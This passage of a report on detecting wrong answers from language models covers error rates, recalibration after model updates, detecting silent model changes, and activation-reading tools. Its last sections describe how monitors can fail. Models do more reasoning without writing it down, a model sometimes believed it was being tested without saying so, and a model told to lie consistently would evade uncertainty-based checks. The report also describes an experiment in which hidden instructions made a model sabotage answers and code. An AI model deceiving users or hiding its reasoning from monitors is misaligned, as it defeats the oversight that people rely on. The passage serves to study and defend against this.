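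Most of that difference must come from the error rates. On the common-sense test, 80 per cent of the answers flagged by a confidence score with an AUC of 0.51 were wrong. Random flagging would do as well if the model got about 80 per cent of the questions wrong.

If the target model's error rates on factual questions and in mathematics differ, the organisation should measure them separately and set a threshold for each subject. A single threshold could give reviewers too many false alarms in one subject and miss too many errors in the other.

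### When the model changes

Every part of this monitor depends on the version of the target model that the organisation tested. The simplest change is in the error rate. If an update lowers it from 40 to 10 per cent but leaves the score distributions for correct and wrong answers unchanged, the AUC stays the same, but the share of flagged answers that are wrong falls from 73 to 31 per cent.

The detector's probabilities will be wrong too. A score that used to mean a 50 per cent chance of error now means about 14 per cent, because the overall error rate has fallen from 40 to 10 per cent. A small set of newly graded answers can correct the probabilities, as Xiao and colleagues showed when they recalibrated a general correctness predictor for a new kind of question.

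A model update can also change what the scores mean, and recalibration won't repair a worse ranking. On SQuAD, Sam and colleagues' classifier had an AUC of 0.949 when trained and tested on Llama 3 8B, but 0.841 when trained on the 3-billion-parameter version and tested on the 8B. On the 70-billion-parameter version, a classifier trained on the 8B had an AUC of 0.830, compared with 0.894 for one trained on the 70B itself. Changing the questions lowered the AUC by a similar amount. For the 70B, the AUC on Natural Questions was 0.896 after training on SQuAD and 0.953 after training on Natural Questions.

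A provider can replace a model or run it at lower numerical precision without changing its name, so the organisation may not know that the model has changed. Replies to follow-up questions can reveal such changes well. Sam and colleagues trained a classifier on these replies that distinguished GPT-4o-mini from GPT-3.5 and two Llama models with an AUC of 0.998. The same method distinguished a 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B from an otherwise identical 32-bit copy with an AUC of 0.98. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be "a helpful and cautious assistant" barely changed its replies. The organisation could therefore repeat a fixed set of questions every week and grade new answers when the pattern of replies shifts.

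The new grades have to include answers that the detector did not flag. Checking only the flagged ones shows how many flags are right, but not how many errors the detector missed. When errors are rare, estimating the share it catches requires grading many answers. At an error rate of 10 per cent, 200 graded answers contain about 20 errors, and an estimate that the detector catches 80 per cent of them has a standard error of 9 percentage points. Lowering the standard error to 4 points takes about 1,000 graded answers.

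### What developers can read

A developer can use every method available to its customers and also read the activations of its own model. For ordinary factual errors, reading activations appears to give a small advantage over using a comparable observer model. Developers are mainly interested in activations for detecting problems that the text may not show.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely towards safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. One reason is a concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported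 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, API customers will also have less written reasoning to check for mistakes.

Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which consists of two copies of the target model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

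Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation accurately, so the description has to carry information about the activation, but training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. Even so, the researchers used the tool to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not write this down, and they confirmed such findings with independent methods.

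### Errors and deception

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists three things that monitoring should detect: mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions, and the pursuit of unapproved strategies. A detector of wrong answers addresses only mistakes, and it may miss deliberate falsehoods because most of the methods above rely on signs of uncertainty. For example, a model that can correctly answer *Sunset Boulevard* but is instructed to name *Evita* could give *Evita* in all ten samples, which would produce a semantic entropy of zero.

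An observer that knows the fact would notice the false title, but couldn't tell whether it was a mistake or a lie. A model can also mislead without saying anything false, for example by leaving out a fact that would change the user's decision, and that answer would still be labeled correct.

Follow-up questions can reveal some deliberate errors. Sam and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini hidden instructions to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly or to put bugs in its programs. A classifier that used the replies to follow-up questions distinguished the manipulated model from the normal one with 93 per cent accuracy on the yes-or-no questions and 100 per cent on the programs. But the classifier learned from labelled examples of a model given such instructions, and no such examples exist for a form of deception that nobody has yet observed.
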